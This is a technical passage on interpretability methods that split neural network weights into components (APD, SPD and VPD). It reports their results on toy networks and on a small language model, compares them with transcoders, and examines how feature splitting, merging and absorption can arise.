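Braun and colleagues tried this on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One was the network from *Toy Models of Superposition* that stores five features in two dimensions. Its weight matrix has one column per feature, and the network needs a column only when that feature is present. APD found the directions of the five columns almost exactly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but its components were about 11% too short. Standard matrix factorizations can't recover all five columns, because they find at most two components in a rank-two matrix.

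A harder network computed x + ReLU(x) for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, but some components also computed part of another. On average, one of the 100 inputs was active at a time. When the researchers allowed an average of one component per sample, more components computed two whole functions. When they allowed 1.28, some functions were spread over several components. Setting L0 too low or too high had caused similar problems in SAEs.

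APD did worst on a network that the researchers had written by hand to compute four functions in two layers. Even in a run they picked as one of the best, some weights ended up in the wrong component.

### Removing random amounts

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dropped both the gradient estimates and the fixed number of components. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which researchers can group into larger components afterwards. A small network for each subcomponent predicts its importance g for the current input, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (needed in full). SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by

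m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays on, while one with an importance of 0 may end up at any strength. Training keeps the output close to the original under these random removals and pushes every g towards zero.

The random amounts matter when two subcomponents cancel. If one adds 3 to the output and the other subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, so a method that always removed them together would classify both as unneeded. Removing a different random amount of each changes the output, which exposes the mistake.

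SPD did better than APD on every toy model that both papers used. In the rows for stored features, the table gives the average cosine similarity to the true weight columns, followed by the ratio of lengths:

| Toy network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998, 0.893 | 1.000, 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996, 0.935 | 1.000, 1.010 |
| 5 features, with an extra matrix that changes nothing | failed | 1.000, 0.992 |
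| 100 functions, 50 neurons, one layer | 100 components, some mixed | 100 input subcomponents, one output block |
| The same in two layers | more mixed components | 100 input subcomponents, one output block |
| 102 functions, 51 neurons, three layers | struggled beyond two layers | 102 input subcomponents, one output block |

The results for several layers depended on the random seed. For the "output block", the half of the network whose matrix carries the neurons' results to the output, the experiment compared two methods without an independently known answer. APD had split this matrix into about 100 components, one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that the network always needs together, in effect a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure which answer was right, and after seeing SPD's result they concluded that APD had been wrong.

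SPD's results still depend on the penalty on importance. When the penalty was too low, one function needed several subcomponents, and when it was too high, the block of 50 broke up into roughly 100 pieces, one for each function.

### Splitting a language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stronger version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Its loss has five terms:

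- the change in the model's predictions under random removals, as in SPD
- the same change when an optimizer chooses the removals that do the most damage
- the total importance of all subcomponents, which plays the part of L0
- an extra penalty on subcomponents that the model needs often
- the squared difference between the subcomponents' sum and the original weights

They added the second term because random removals rarely include the worst case. Without it, an optimizer could find removals of supposedly unneeded subcomponents that made the predictions worse than chance.

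VPD had room for 38,912 subcomponents in 24 weight matrices and used about 10,000. A token needed 205 of them on average. The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the subcomponents, 2.84 with random removals, and 2.94 with only the subcomponents whose importance was above zero. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the subcomponents that VPD treats as unneeded still contribute a good deal.

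The optimizer caused much more damage. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, and 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this is less robust than they would like, but argue that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict. Suppose 100 unused circuits each add noise of size 0.01 to the output, positive for half of the circuits and negative for the other half. The noise normally cancels almost completely, but an optimizer that removes only the negative half leaves a total of 0.5. To make this harder, they test one set of removals on a whole batch of texts at a time. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

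Some subcomponents performed computations that earlier methods struggle to isolate. In one attention layer, a pair of subcomponents directed attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced that attention, while removing other subcomponents of the same matrix had little effect. The researchers also edited an emoticon subcomponent by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with "o". The edit worked, but the researchers had chosen an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects.

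### Comparison with transcoders

When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs of this model, VPD increased the prediction loss less than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders with the same number of active units. This was also true when they counted active weights instead. But they had trained VPD on the model's output and these transcoders on each layer's output. When they trained the transcoders on the model's output too, VPD's lead disappeared. The best per-layer transcoders with 16 active latents raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

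Those transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained under. Some were trained on the original activations at every layer, and others on activations that already contained errors from the transcoders in earlier layers. Swapping the conditions raised the loss by 1.6 to 3.5. VPD's increase in loss stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 under all the conditions tested. This is good evidence that the output-trained transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors, and that VPD relied less on such compensation.

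VPD's subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder latents, provided the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey co-wrote all three papers on these methods, so the comparisons come from the methods' own developers.

### Whether splitting can return

An SAE or transcoder can always lower L0 by adding narrower latents. This is much harder with weights if the output must stay the same when any combination of the inactive components is removed. For example, some language models place the days of the week on a circle. Suppose a matrix passes the circle's two coordinates on unchanged. With seven components, each reading and writing the direction of one day, only one would need to be active per day. But the seven add up to 3.5 times the original matrix, so an eighth component has to subtract 2.5 times that matrix. The output for Monday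 is right when only Monday's component is on, but when the eighth is also on, it points the opposite way and is 1.5 times as long. This split therefore fails the removal test, while a split into two components, one for each coordinate, passes.

The experiments support this argument. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual amount, and VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time (counted differently from the figure above). In contrast, the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary size.

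They also matched units between small and large versions by the directions they write, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. In a 4,000-latent transcoder, 57% of the latents had several matches in a 32,000-latent one, compared with 2.7% of units for VPD. This result is weaker than it looks, because VPD's units often have no close match in another run. Between runs that differed only in their random seed, the average best similarity of the written directions was 0.48.

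### Whether merging can return

Limiting subcomponents to rank one doesn't fully prevent merging. Two rank-one matrices that read from the same direction or write to the same direction sum to another rank-one matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some VPD runs, where a subcomponent seemed to do one job when the activation pointed along its direction and an unrelated job when it pointed the opposite way.

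The penalty on frequent use is there to separate such pairs. If importance is always 0 or 1 and the model needs a subcomponent on s tokens of a batch, the two penalties on importance are proportional to

s + ½ s log₂(1 + s)

Suppose two mechanisms can share a subcomponent, and the model needs each on 1,000 of the roughly 33,000 tokens in a batch.

| Tokens that need both | Penalty if separate | Penalty if merged |
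|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,967 | 12,967 |
| 200 | 11,967 | 11,533 |

Without the logarithmic term, the first row would be a tie. With it, separate subcomponents score better if the mechanisms never occur together, but merging scores better once they share about 140 tokens. A moderate correlation is enough to make merging better, as it was when researchers measured SAE codes in bits. But two mechanisms in a weight matrix must also share a direction before they can merge.

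Absorption can also return when the weights are split. Without their thresholds, the animal and elephant latents from the earlier proof are two rank-one matrices, and at every degree of absorption they add up to the same matrix, which passes both features on unchanged. At full absorption, the animal component outputs zero for an elephant, so removing any amount of it makes no difference. The average number of needed components falls, as L0 did. This split meets all three requirements, and both penalties on importance are lower for it. The example depends on the two features having equal strengths. The toy models in the first two papers contained no hierarchy like the one between animal and elephant, so the problem couldn't have appeared in them.

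Splitting the weights handles the coloured shapes better than splitting the activations. A component has no threshold, so its responses to a blue square and a red circle must have the same sum as its responses to a red square and a blue circle. No component can therefore respond only to blue squares, which rules out a dictionary of whole objects. If a matrix's output depends on colour but not shape, splitting it into "blue" and "red" components leaves one component active per object, which is the minimum.

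A matrix that passes on both colour and shape can still be split into components that mix the two to some extent. One component can read "blue" and write "blue" plus "circle", another can do the same for "red", and a third can read "square" and write "square" minus "circle". A fourth, which outputs zero for all four objects, makes the components sum exactly to the original matrix. Circles then need one active component and squares need two, an average of 1.5, while fully separate components need 2. Minimizing the number of active components again favours a mixture, because every object in the data has exactly one shape.

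### Short descriptions of weights and of computations

These methods still minimize the number of active units, but as one term among several, and the units are now parts of the model itself. This removes some of the patterns that distort an SAE's latents. In the earlier example of a network that computes 2x + y, the weights form a matrix of rank one, so a single component replaces the SAE's latents for arcs. These methods move from features of the activations towards features of the model, but absorption shows that patterns in the data can still affect how the weights are divided.

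Bushnaq and colleagues also note that their loss favors a short description of the weights needed for an input, whereas they want a short description of the computation, including what happens at each nonlinear step. They regard the weights as only a stand-in for the computation.

The two lengths can differ in either direction. Copying an activation of 768 numbers is a trivial computation, but the matrix that does it has rank 768. In the hand-written XOR circuit described earlier, a single rank-one matrix adds the four inputs of the last neuron, ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1). This neuron checks whether both XORs are true. If its offset were 0, it would count how many are true. The matrix is the same in both cases, so a list of the needed components wouldn't distinguish the two computations.

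VPD also doesn't count the length of the rule that decides which subcomponents an input needs. That rule is an eight-layer network that uses activations from every layer and later tokens in the text. Its stated dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model. A list of 205 subcomponents may be short, but VPD doesn't provide a short explanation of why the token needed them. Removing the other subcomponents in harmful combinations limits how much the rule can hide, but only to the extent that the model withstands those removals.

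The graphs that Bushnaq and colleagues draw between subcomponents have a similar limit. They show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but nobody can calculate the model's output from them alone. The researchers have begun to study how subcomponents interact at individual neurons, and they say the field lacks a general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

Bushnaq and colleagues also don't know whether a language model has a single correct set of mechanisms. Between training runs, the average best similarity was 0.52 for the directions that VPD's subcomponents read and 0.28 for whole subcomponents. Ordinary per-layer transcoders reached 0.81 in the same kind of test. Poor training could explain the low figures, but they suggest that many different sets of components may describe the same weights equally well.
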